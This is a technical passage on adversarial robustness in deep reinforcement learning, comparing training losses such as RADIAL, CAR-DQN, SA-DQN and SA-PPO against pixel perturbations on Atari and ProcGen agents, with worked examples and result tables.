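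Pedley and colleagues state the theorem for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets ε, but the proof covers only ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget, which applies to each of d inputs separately, has to be multiplied by √d to convert it to an ℓ2 budget, so 1/255 per pixel becomes 0.66 for a stack of four Atari frames. At γ = 0.99, the certificate would then be informative only if L̃ were below about 0.04, which means the logits could hardly change with the screen.

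The product of norms also overestimates sensitivity. For the small network at a budget of 0.1 per input, it gives a limit of 0.26 on the total variation distance even with the corrected constant, while the largest distance any perturbation can cause is 0.06. Wide layers make the overestimate worse. A random 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix, a common initialization, does not stretch changes in its input, but its factor in L̃ is well over 10.

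Pedley and colleagues also give a sharper bound based on the Jacobian J(s), the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each input at the state s. With c as the softmax constant,

$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\big) \le c\,\Big(\|J(s)\|\,\|\delta\|_2 + \tfrac12 \beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2\Big)$$

where δ is now the perturbation of the input, ‖J(s)‖ is the Jacobian's spectral norm, and β limits how quickly the Jacobian changes as the input moves. This reflects the network's behaviour near the actual observation instead of a worst case over all inputs. But a ReLU network's slopes jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β covers a perturbation that crosses such a point. Pruning can also increase this bound, as Pedley and colleagues acknowledge.

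Their abstract claims that "pruning never makes the policy less robust", but the theorem shows only that one upper bound on the loss does not rise. The loss itself can still grow below that bound. Suppose the gap between two logits is 1 + 5h₁ − 5h₂, and both hidden units equal the same positive input x. The two terms cancel, so the gap is always 1 and no perturbation changes the greedy action. Pruning the weight on h₁ improves the certificate but leaves a gap of 1 − 5x. At x = 0.15 the gap is 0.25, and a perturbation of 0.1 can turn it into −0.25, which changes the greedy action.

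Like the bound it builds on, the certificate does not measure the ordinary return, so a policy with every weight pruned gets a perfect certificate even if it plays badly. A second theorem by Pedley and colleagues adds a term for the ordinary return lost through pruning. This term grows with the total size of the removed weights. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed set of weights, and training after a pruning step can enlarge the remaining ones.

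Their experiments cover PPO on three simulated robots with continuous actions, and none use a categorical policy. Moderate pruning often raised the score under attack. They tried four ways of choosing which weights to prune, and for each they picked the pruning level with the best combination of ordinary and attacked scores. At those levels, the average score under attack was between 0.90 and 1.37 times that of the unpruned policy, and it was higher in eleven of twelve cases. Because they selected the levels partly on this score, the gains would probably be smaller in a fresh test. On Walker2d, the score under attack rose at first, then collapsed once they had pruned more than half of the weights.

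## Training on the worst-case value of the loss

Bounds on a network's outputs are also useful during training. Interval bound propagation consists of simple operations on the weights, so a training algorithm can calculate how a change in each weight would widen or narrow the bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues use this in RADIAL, short for "robust adversarial loss", which mixes a second loss with the one that DQN, A3C or PPO already minimises:

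$$L = \kappa L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa) L_{\text{adv}}$$

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. L_adv is either a penalty on overlap between the actions' score intervals or an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation. Lowering this upper bound usually lowers the loss under attack too, but sometimes it only brings the bound closer to that loss. Training needs no attacks, because the agent plays on clean observations and IBP replaces the gradient search for a harmful perturbation.

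### The squared error of a DQN

A DQN's loss is the squared difference between a target y and the estimate Q(s, a). As the estimate moves away from the target in either direction, the loss grows. If a perturbation can move the estimate anywhere within an interval, the largest loss is therefore at whichever end of the interval lies further from the target. With lower and upper limits marked by bars, RADIAL's loss for one transition is

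$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\big\{(y - \underline{Q}(s,a))^2,\ (y - \overline{Q}(s,a))^2\big\} + \sum_{b \ne a} \max\big\{(Q(s,b) - \underline{Q}(s,b))^2,\ (Q(s,b) - \overline{Q}(s,b))^2\big\}$$

In the earlier example, the target is 10.9 and the estimate is 10.5. If perturbations can change the estimate by up to 0.3, it lies between 10.2 and 10.8. The squared error is 0.49 at the lower end and 0.01 at the upper end, so the first term is 0.49, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.16.

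The sum covers the actions that the agent did not take. The ordinary loss has no target for them because the agent never saw their outcomes, but a greedy policy compares the values of all actions. RADIAL therefore penalises how far a perturbation can move each of these values from its clean estimate. A single other action with a value of 10 ± 0.3 adds 0.09, bringing L_adv to 0.58. These terms are never negative, so the total remains an upper bound. With κ = 0.8, the whole loss is about 0.24.

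Wu and Vorobeychik's curriculum uses a loss of the same form as RADIAL's, but evaluates it at one perturbation found by an attack. RADIAL evaluates the loss at the ends of the intervals, which may be values that no real perturbation can produce.

L_adv is a strict upper bound on the loss only if perturbations leave the state value V(s) unchanged. The agents are dueling DQNs, whose networks compute V(s) and an advantage for each action in separate output layers and add them to get Q. Oikarinen and colleagues bound only the advantages and keep V(s) at its clean value. In the example, a perturbation that also lowered V(s) by 1 could push the estimate down to 9.2 and the squared error up to 2.89, well above the supposed maximum of 0.49. This omission does not affect the greedy action, since a change in V(s) shifts all Q-values equally.

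### The policy term of A3C

In A3C, the term that trains the policy is −A log π(a | s). When the advantage A is positive, this term is largest if the sampled action has its lowest possible probability. When A is negative, it is largest if the action has its highest. RADIAL substitutes these limits for the ordinary probability:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \underline{\pi}(a \mid s) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \overline{\pi}(a \mid s) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

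When every logit in the running example is uncertain by 0.3, the first action's probability is nominally 0.665 and lies between 0.522 and 0.784. With an advantage of +1, the policy term rises from 0.408 to −log 0.522 = 0.651. With an advantage of −1, it rises from −0.408 to log 0.784 = −0.244.

The two cases together show how this loss encourages robustness. Suppose the agent samples the first action equally often with advantages of +1 and −1. The two ordinary terms cancel, so on their own they would leave the policy unchanged. The two worst-case terms add up to 0.407, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. Training can reduce this sum only by bringing those two probabilities closer together.

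Each limit is a worst case for one sampled action. If the first action has a positive advantage and the other two have negative ones, RADIAL uses probabilities of 0.522, 0.371 and 0.153. These sum to 1.046, so no single perturbation can produce all three. An attacker has to choose a perturbation before the agent samples its action, so the same perturbation applies to every action the agent might take.

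In the example, the gap between RADIAL's bound and the actual worst case is moderate. If the advantages are +1, −1 and −1 and the data contain each action once, the ordinary policy terms add up to −3.41 and RADIAL's bound is −2.22. The most harmful single change to the logits, which lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the others by 0.3, gives a sum of −2.45.

### PPO and the effect of clipping

PPO uses the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one. The old probability comes from the policy that gathered the data on clean observations, so Oikarinen and colleagues leave it unchanged and bound only the new one. As with A3C, they use the lower bound when the advantage is positive and the upper bound when it is negative.

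Clipping could in principle break this rule, since it makes the loss flat over part of its range. The loss simplifies to

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = \begin{cases} -A\,\min(\rho,\ 1+\eta) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ |A|\,\max(\rho,\ 1-\eta) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

For a positive advantage, the loss falls as the ratio ρ rises, then stays flat once ρ reaches 1 + η. For a negative advantage, the loss is flat until ρ reaches 1 − η, then rises. The loss never reverses direction, so it is still largest at the lowest ratio when the advantage is positive and at the highest ratio when the advantage is negative.

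Using the worst-case loss also changes when clipping takes effect. In the earlier example with an old probability of 0.5, η = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the ordinary loss is already flat at −1.2. The worst-case ratio is only 0.522/0.5 = 1.04, which gives a loss of −1.04, so training can still lower it. With an advantage of −1, the worst-case ratio is 1.57, which gives a loss of 1.57, compared with an ordinary loss of 1.33.

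For the positive advantage, the worst-case loss keeps decreasing until the action's lowest probability reaches 0.6. Training can raise this lowest probability by narrowing the interval, which makes the policy more robust, or by shifting the whole interval up. If the logits can still vary by 0.3 in either direction, the clean probability has to reach 0.73, or 1.46 times its old value. RADIAL can therefore encourage larger policy updates than ordinary PPO, whose loss stops decreasing once the probability reaches 1.2 times its old value.

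### What the bound leaves out

RADIAL bounds only the policy term of the A3C and PPO losses. It computes the advantage, the value error and the entropy on clean observations. Leaving the value error unbounded matters little for the finished agent, which does not use its value estimate to choose actions. The entropy term is also very small. For example, raising the first logit by 0.3 and lowering the others by 0.3 reduces the entropy from 0.83 to 0.65, which adds only about 0.002 to the loss at the weight of 0.01 used for A3C.

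A more serious limitation is that a small loss does not guarantee that perturbations cannot change the agent's action. Suppose a DQN's target and its estimate for the action taken are both 10.5, its estimate for another action is 10.4, and perturbations can change either estimate by up to 0.1. The bound on the loss is only 0.02, but the two estimates' intervals overlap, so a perturbation might reverse the order of the actions. If the gap is 0.1 in every state and the attacker forces the worse action each time, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points of return.

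The loss also covers only the frames in the training data, which come from play without an attack. An attack can lead the agent into parts of the game that it rarely saw during training. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defense" because training on bounds provides no certificates for unseen data. Andam and colleagues address the return more directly by estimating worst-case performance from trajectories collected during ordinary training.

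### Raising the budget gradually

All RADIAL agents start with ordinary training, and the perturbation budget then rises gradually from near zero to its full size, which is 1/255 for the Atari and ProcGen agents. If the full budget applied from the start, the wide output intervals of a network not yet trained for robustness would probably dominate the loss, and the easiest way to narrow them would be to make the outputs nearly the same for every observation.

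| Agent | Ordinary training | Robust training | Budget reaches 1/255 after | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Atari | 6 million steps | 4.5 million steps | 4 million robust steps | 0.8 |
| A3C, Atari | 20 million steps | 10 million steps | two thirds of robust training | 0.8 or 0.9 |
| PPO, ProcGen | 2.5 million steps | 22.5 million steps | exponential, then linear growth | 0.5 |

The PPO schedule starts at a perturbation budget of 10⁻¹⁰. Oikarinen and colleagues chose κ for DQN and A3C by trying several values on Pong, but did not tune it for PPO. Robust training of a ProcGen agent took about 8 hours, compared with 4 for ordinary training.

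On Atari, the strict upper bound gave mixed results. The table shows average scores over 20 games under the ten-step gradient attack, and the share of actions that the bounds certified at a budget of 1/255. Freeway has no A3C agent because A3C did not learn that game.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 9.9 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 95% |
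| Pong | A3C | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 98% |
| Freeway | DQN | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 100% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,318.5 | 1,268.5 | 1,258.0 | 1,063.5 | 81% |
| BankHeist | A3C | 760.0 | 704.5 | 517.0 | 313.5 | 63% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 40,815 | 4,240 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 32,545 | 30,930 | 28,690 | 29,485 | 93% |

The A3C agents on Pong and RoadRunner kept almost all of their unattacked score and still performed well under attacks with five times the perturbation budget used in training. On BankHeist, the unattacked A3C score fell from 1,109 to 760. The DQN results varied even more. The BankHeist agent did well, but the RoadRunner agent had no certified actions and its score collapsed under attack.

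On Freeway, the bounds certified every action of the DQN agent, but the agent scored only 21.8, compared with 33.9 for an ordinary DQN. Its average score was identical at every budget, as it would be if the agent always took the same action. Such a policy is perfectly robust but cannot respond to the state, like "always stay" in the three-state ring.

The DQN loss may suit this problem poorly because it penalises the width of every Q-value interval, even where the best action has a much higher value than the others. It can also give only a small penalty to a narrow interval that is still wide enough to reverse the order of two actions with close values. The penalty on overlapping intervals addresses the order of the actions directly, and it did better in every game tested.

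### PPO on ProcGen

Oikarinen and colleagues used the strict upper bound for all their PPO agents. For ProcGen, they trained each agent on 200 levels of one game, then tested it on those levels and on the game's full range of levels, most of which it had not trained on. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes for greedy versions of the policies.

| Game | Levels | PPO, no attack | PPO, 5/255 | RADIAL-PPO, no attack | RADIAL-PPO, 5/255 |
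|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | Training | 30.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Fruitbot | Full range | 26.1 | 8.5 | 26.1 | 25.8 |
| CoinRun | Training | 8.3 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| CoinRun | Full range | 6.7 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jumper | Training | 8.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Jumper | Full range | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

RADIAL-PPO's scores barely changed under attack, even though the test budget was five times the training budget. Robust training lowered the unattacked score on the training levels by 7% on Fruitbot, 14% on CoinRun and 24% on Jumper. On the full range of levels, it lowered the unattacked score only on Jumper, by 9%. Part of the skill that the robust agents lost was therefore specific to the training levels.

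The number of training levels also affects performance. In a separate comparison on Fruitbot, RADIAL-PPO generally matched ordinary PPO on the full range of levels without an attack, but performed poorly when trained on only 10 levels.

On the CoinRun training levels, the gap between ordinary PPO and RADIAL-PPO under attack is smaller when the policies sample their actions. At 5/255, ordinary PPO scored 3.3 when it acted greedily and 6.4 when it sampled, while RADIAL-PPO scored 7.3 and 7.9 respectively. Much of ordinary PPO's weakness on CoinRun therefore comes from greedy play, perhaps because a greedy agent can get stuck repeating the same mistake. Sampling did not help on Fruitbot, where ordinary PPO scored 8.6 at 5/255 and RADIAL-PPO's unattacked score fell to 24.6.

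All the ProcGen scores under attack come from the untargeted ten-step attack. Oikarinen and colleagues report no certified-action rates for these games, so a stronger attack could still lower RADIAL-PPO's scores.

### Why a small average error is not enough

RADIAL's loss still averages over the frames in the training data. Li and colleagues argue that robustness requires control of the largest error, and that averages are the reason ordinary DQNs are fragile. Their earlier spike example concerned the distance between a learned Q-function and the optimal one, Q*. Training cannot measure that distance because nobody knows Q*. It works instead with the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and the value that the next step implies:

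$$\Big|\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] - Q(s,a)\,\Big|$$

If this error is zero everywhere, Q equals Q*. In practice the error is small but not zero, so it matters how far Q can then be from Q*.

The largest errors have a simple relationship. Let D be the largest distance between Q and Q*, and E the largest Bellman error. Taking one step with the Bellman equation shrinks the distance to at most γD, and the estimate differs from the result of that step by at most E. So D is at most E + γD, which gives

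$$D \le \frac{E}{1-\gamma}$$

If γ = 0.99 and the Bellman error is at most 0.001 for every state-action pair, every estimated Q-value is within 0.1 of its optimal value. The best action in a state therefore has the highest estimate whenever its optimal value exceeds that of every other action by more than 0.2.

No such relationship holds for the average error. In the earlier example, fifty spikes covered only 0.005% of the line of states, but the attacker could reach one from every state. If a wrong action's value is too high by 1 inside the spikes, they add only about 0.00005 to the average Bellman error, but the largest distance from Q* is still 1. Squaring the error does not help, because 1 squared is still 1. Li and colleagues prove that for some tasks no such average can control the largest distance, whatever power the error is raised to.

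In their longer paper, Li and colleagues leave the question of how agents learn fragile networks to future work. Besides the largest error, one could control how steeply the network's outputs change. Limiting this would prevent high, narrow spikes, because they need steep sides.

### From the largest error to CAR-DQN

CAR-DQN, short for "consistent adversarial robust DQN", tries to minimise the largest Bellman error. DQN's loss weights each state and action by how often they come up in play, and Li and colleagues keep this weight, written d(s, a). They also search the neighbourhood of each state for the perturbed observation with the largest error. With TQ(s, a) for the value that the next step implies, the objective is

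$$\sup_{s,a}\ d(s,a)\ \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big|\,TQ(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a)\,\big|$$

The supremum, written "sup", is the largest value or, if there is none, the limit that the values approach. The weight d weakens the link to robustness because an error in a state that the agent visits a thousand times less often counts a thousand times less, and an attacker may steer the agent towards such a state. The theory addresses this by requiring a minimum visiting rate for every state and action. Exploration can provide this minimum, but it would be close to zero in a game with an enormous number of possible screens.

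The objective also depends on TQ(ŝ, a), the value that follows from the perturbed observation ŝ. Training cannot sample this value because the game continues from the true state s. Li and colleagues therefore replace it with TQ(s, a), which DQN already estimates as its target y. They prove that the replacement changes the objective by at most the largest weighted difference between the two values. This difference is small when rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state.

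In Atari, a perturbed frame usually shows no real state of the game, so it has no next step of its own. The reward and the next frame depend on the true state, so y is also the right target for the perturbed frame. This is a better justification for using y there than smoothness is.

Finally, the largest error over all states is out of reach, so CAR-DQN uses a batch of transitions from the replay buffer. Write Eᵢ for the largest error that a perturbation can cause on transition i:

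$$E_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)} |y_i - Q(\hat s, a_i)|, \qquad L_{\text{CAR}} = \sum_i \alpha_i E_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{E_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{E_j/\lambda}}$$

The weights α favour transitions with large errors. If λ is close to 0, only the largest error counts, and if λ is very large, the loss is the plain average. Li and colleagues normally use λ = 1. For a batch with errors of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the weights are then 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and the loss is 0.46, which is much closer to the average of 0.4 than to the maximum of 0.7.

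The error Eᵢ is closely related to RADIAL's bound for DQN. In the example with a target of 10.9 and an estimate between 10.2 and 10.8, Eᵢ is 0.7, and RADIAL's first term is its square, 0.49. In practice CAR-DQN replaces the absolute error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it is even closer to RADIAL's term. Unlike RADIAL, CAR-DQN has no terms for the actions not taken, does not mix in the ordinary loss, and weights the transitions in a batch unequally.

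### How CAR-DQN performs on Atari

Li and colleagues calculate Eᵢ either with a gradient attack (PGD), whose result can be too low, or with IBP, whose result can be too high. Both versions start from the standard DQN of Zhang and colleagues and train for another 4.5 million steps, while the budget rises to 1/255 over the first 4 million. The longer paper by Li and colleagues gives these averages over 50 games under the ten-step attack:

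| Game | Version | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 16.8 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | IBP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 99% |
| Freeway | PGD | 34.0 | 33.7 | 25.8 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Freeway | IBP | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 98% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,307.0 | 1,243.2 | 908.2 | 83.0 | 0% |
| BankHeist | IBP | 1,349.6 | 1,347.6 | 1,332.0 | 1,191.0 | 97% |
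| RoadRunner | PGD | 49,700 | 43,286 | 25,740 | 2,574 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | IBP | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 76% |

Under an attack at the training budget, the IBP version's score barely drops, and neither version performs much worse than the standard DQN without an attack. On RoadRunner, both score higher without an attack than the standard DQN, which scored 41,492. Extra training explains only part of this gain, since an agent given extra training with the average error scored 43,795.

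The PGD version is nearly as robust at 1/255 but much less so at larger budgets, and the bounds certify none of its actions. Li and colleagues say that their loss can guarantee robustness at the training budget, but that would require the remaining loss to be small enough in every state. Even the IBP version has no certificate for about a quarter of its actions on RoadRunner.

On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN with the overlap penalty still outperforms CAR-DQN when the attack budget exceeds the training budget, scoring 42,162 at 3/255. When Li and colleagues trained both methods at 5/255, CAR-DQN did better. It scored 39,235 under a 5/255 attack and 42,545 without an attack, compared with 34,826 and 35,160 for RADIAL-DQN. Training took about 14 hours for CAR-DQN and about 12 for RADIAL-DQN.

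To test their argument about the largest error, Li and colleagues also trained agents with average errors and varied λ. The scores below are from the ten-step attack at 1/255. The agents in all rows with a worst perturbation were trained with IBP.

| What training minimises | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, clean frames | −21.0 | 0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Average squared error, clean frames | −21.0 | 21.7 | 18.5 | 0 |
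| Worst perturbation, plain average over batch | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316.0 | 36,760 |
| Worst perturbation, λ = 1 | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,356.5 | 48,230 |
| Worst perturbation, largest error in batch only | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,288.5 | 24,540 |

The big improvement comes between the second and third rows, when training starts to use the worst perturbation of each frame while still averaging over the batch. Giving more weight to large errors helps further, especially on RoadRunner, but using only the largest error does worse there because it discards the rest of the batch. The experiment therefore supports controlling the largest error around each observed frame, which RADIAL also does, more than controlling the largest error across all frames.

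### CAR-PPO

The 2025 paper extends the argument to policies that output probabilities. Li and colleagues describe each PPO update as an attempt to match an improved policy, and measure the remaining mismatch by KL divergence. As with Q-values, a policy can have a small average mismatch and still choose the wrong action in narrow regions. For each sampled action, CAR-PPO searches for the perturbation that makes PPO's clipped loss largest. It then weights the samples with the same exponential rule and adds the result to the ordinary loss.

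For a single sample, CAR-PPO's policy term is the same quantity that RADIAL bounds. CAR-PPO estimates it with a gradient search, with or without added noise, so its estimate never exceeds the true worst case, while RADIAL computes an upper bound. Both methods compute the entropy on clean observations.

Li and colleagues tested CAR-PPO only on four simulated robots with continuous actions. On all four, its lowest average score under six attacks was higher than that of the other robust methods. The largest gain was on Walker2d, where CAR-PPO's lowest score was 4,303 and the best alternative's was 1,064. That result used λ = 100 and depended heavily on this choice, since the lowest score was 1,098 with λ = 10 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. The objective would also work for a categorical policy, but these experiments do not show how well.

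## Penalising changes in the chosen action

A perturbation changes a greedy agent's action only if it changes which action scores highest, but RADIAL's strict upper bound penalises any change in a Q-value. Other penalties, added to the ordinary training loss, therefore target the choice of action itself. They measure the gap between the best and next-best actions, the change in the action probabilities, or the overlap between the actions' score intervals.

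### A hinge on the gap between scores

Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty for SA-DQN, short for "state-adversarial DQN", from their bound on lost return. For a greedy policy, the total variation distance in that bound jumps from 0 to 1 when the top action changes. Such a jump gives gradient training no direction to follow, so they penalise the gap between the scores instead. With a* as the best action at the true observation, the penalty is

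$$R_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

The bracket measures how much higher a rival action scores than a* at the perturbed observation, so it is negative when a* scores higher. Once a* leads by at least the margin c under every allowed perturbation, the penalty stays at −c and training no longer pushes the scores apart.

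In this example, the Q-values are the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 from the running example, and perturbations can move each by up to 0.3. In the worst case, the second action's value rises to 1.3 and the first's falls to 1.7, so the bracket is 1.3 − 1.7 = −0.4. If c is 1, the penalty is still 0.6 above its minimum. If perturbations can instead move each value by up to 0.6, the bracket is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the action might change.

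In each state, the hinge loss depends only on the alternative action with the Q-value closest to that of the chosen action, which is often the least harmful alternative. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 4, the loss depends on the second action, although switching to it lowers the Q-value by only 0.1.

### The KL penalty for a categorical policy

For policies that output probabilities, Zhang and colleagues proposed SA-PPO, which penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions at the true and the perturbed observation. They write the penalty out only for continuous actions. For a categorical policy it becomes

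$$R_{\text{PPO}} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid \hat s)}$$

This is the quantity that the maximal action difference attack maximises, so SA-PPO trains the policy to resist that attack. The divergence also limits the total variation distance, which connects the penalty to the worst-case return:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \sqrt{\tfrac12 \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)}$$

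The inequality depends on the largest divergence in any state, but training adds up the divergences in the states the agent visited. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of return.

In the running example, the largest divergence is 0.042 when each logit is uncertain by 0.3, and 0.173 when the uncertainty is 0.6. Whether a greedy policy would change its action depends on how close the probabilities of the top two actions were before the perturbation. To reverse their order, a perturbation must at least make the two probabilities equal. The divergence needed for this is smallest when both actions get the average of their old probabilities and the third action's probability stays the same. If the top two probabilities start at 0.665 and 0.245, this minimum is 0.10, so any smaller divergence leaves the greedy action unchanged. The minimum is only 0.006 if they start at 0.5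 and 0.4.

The KL penalty is thus better suited to a policy that samples its actions than to a greedy one. However, a PPO policy can lower the penalty simply by making all its actions more nearly equal in probability, because its logits, unlike Q-values, don't have to match targets. Only the ordinary PPO loss counteracts this.

### The overlap loss

RADIAL's second loss, from Oikarinen and colleagues, uses the lower and upper limits on each action's score. Let a be the action the agent took, and let Δ_b be the amount by which action b is worse, or 0 if b is at least as good:

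$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_b \Delta_b \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,b) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 \Delta_b\Big), \qquad \Delta_b = \max\big(0,\ Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big)$$

The second factor, the overlap, is the worse action's highest score minus the chosen action's lowest, plus a margin of half the unperturbed gap. The first factor weights the overlap by how much worse b is, since swapping two nearly equal actions does little harm. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3, the second action's overlap is 1.3 − 1.7 + 0.5 = 0.1, and its weight is 1. The third action's overlap is 0.3 − 1.7 + 1 = −0.4, which counts as 0, so the loss is 0.1.

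Training treats Δ_b as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by rating all actions as equally good, instead of making its scores more stable.

For A3C, Oikarinen and colleagues measure the overlap between logits and weight it by the difference between the unperturbed probabilities:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_b \max\big(0,\ \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(b \mid s)\big) \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \overline{z}_b - \underline{z}_a + \tfrac12 \max(0,\ z_a - z_b)\Big)$$

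When the agent takes the first action in the running example, the weights are 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420 for the second action and 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575 for the third. At an uncertainty of 0.3 only the second action contributes, and the loss is 0.420 × 0.1 = 0.042. At 0.6 the overlaps are 0.7 and 0.2, so the loss is 0.420 × 0.7 + 0.575 × 0.2 = 0.409.

The table compares the penalties on the same three scores, read as Q-values for the DQN columns and as logits for the other two.

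| Uncertainty of each score | Greedy action certified | Hinge, c = 1 | Overlap, DQN | Overlap, A3C | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | yes | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | yes | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.409 | 0.173 |

The overlap loss stays at zero until the uncertainty reaches 0.25, a quarter of the gap between the top two scores. The KL penalty is positive for any change in the probabilities. (That the last two columns agree at 0.3 is a coincidence.)

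The overlap loss needs a separate score for every action. A network for continuous actions usually outputs only the centre of a distribution, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the strict upper bound for PPO, which they also tested on robots.

### What a small overlap loss guarantees

The overlap loss is not an upper bound on the training loss. Suppose the agent in the running example takes the first action with an advantage of +1, and each logit is uncertain by 0.3. A3C's policy term can then rise to 0.651, but the overlap loss is only 0.042. If the agent takes the third action instead, the overlap loss is zero because no action has a lower probability, while the policy term is 2.408 even before any perturbation.

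The overlap loss contains neither the reward nor the advantage, so it protects the agent's current ranking of the actions whether or not that ranking is right. If the top action turns out badly, the ordinary loss has to lower its probability while the overlap loss may still be keeping its logit above the others.

If the agent took its highest-scoring action, zero overlap loss certifies that no allowed perturbation in that state can make a worse action win. Every worse action's upper limit then lies below the chosen action's lower limit by at least half the gap between their unperturbed scores. After an exploratory move, however, the loss can be zero even when the greedy action is easy to change. An exact tie also adds nothing to the loss, because its weight is zero.

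A small but positive loss also limits the harm. If a perturbation can make the agent switch from its best action to one whose Q-value is lower by Δ, the two intervals must meet. The overlap is then at least the margin, Δ/2, and after weighting by Δ the loss in that state is at least Δ²/2. So if the loss is at most 0.005 in every state, an attacker can only force switches that lower the Q-value by 0.1 or less. If the Q-values are also optimal, the return at γ = 0.99 falls by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points.

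For a DQN, the strict upper bound gives the same limit. If two intervals centred on the unperturbed estimates meet, their radii add up to at least Δ, so the squares of the radii add up to at least Δ²/2. The strict bound contains at least these squares. The overlap loss therefore protects the greedy action at least as well as the strict bound does, although it lacks the strict bound's guarantee on the training loss.

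### Why the overlap loss trained better

Oikarinen and colleagues trained DQN and A3C agents with each loss, at a budget of 1/255, and tested them with the ten-step gradient attack. They also used a budget of 1/255 to certify actions.

| Game | Agent | Overlap, no attack | Strict bound, no attack | Overlap, 5/255 | Strict bound, 5/255 | Certified, overlap | Certified, strict bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
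| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | 9.9 | 21.0 | 1.1 | 89% | 95% |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 76% | 98% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.2 | 21.75 | 29.1 | 21.75 | 99.8% | 100% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,318.5 | 1,182.5 | 1,063.5 | 98% | 81% |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,036.5 | 760.0 | 712.0 | 313.5 | 72% | 63% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 44,495 | 40,815 | 23,820 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,825 | 32,545 | 31,545 | 29,485 | 92% | 93% |

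The overlap loss gave the higher score in every row, with and without an attack. The strict bound certified more actions in four of the seven rows, so certification does not explain the difference in scores. On Pong and Freeway, the DQN agents trained with the strict bound made stable choices but played badly.

The most likely reason is that Oikarinen and colleagues designed the overlap loss to narrow the intervals around action values only as far as robust play requires. If two actions have values of 10.5 and 5, each uncertain by 1, no perturbation can reverse their order, so the overlap loss is zero. The strict bound is 2 even if the first estimate matches its target exactly, so training on it keeps narrowing intervals that already don't overlap. A network can narrow them by responding less to the screen, and the Freeway agent's identical scores at every budget suggest that it did so.

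The strict bound may also interfere with learning. If the estimate is off by e and its interval has radius r, the bound on the squared error is

$$(|e| + r)^2 = e^2 + 2|e|r + r^2$$

The middle term penalises a wide interval more heavily when the estimate is far from its target. These errors are large early in training and in states with unpredictable rewards, where the network's output most needs to respond to its input. The overlap loss has no such term. This explanation fits the DQN results, but nobody has tested it directly.

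The A3C tests probably favoured the overlap loss because the agents played greedily. A greedy agent uses only the order of the logits, which the overlap loss protects. The strict bound also limits how far the probabilities move, which would matter more if the agents sampled their actions. The two losses differ in size, so the weight κ that suits one may not suit the other.

### Margins that distort the scores

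The margin sets how far the chosen action's value must exceed the values of the other actions. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN requires a fixed margin of 1, even though the true values of two actions are often much closer together. At γ = 0.99, collecting a reward of 1 one step later lowers the return by only about 0.01, so in many frames a move that delays the reward by a step is worth almost as much as the best move.

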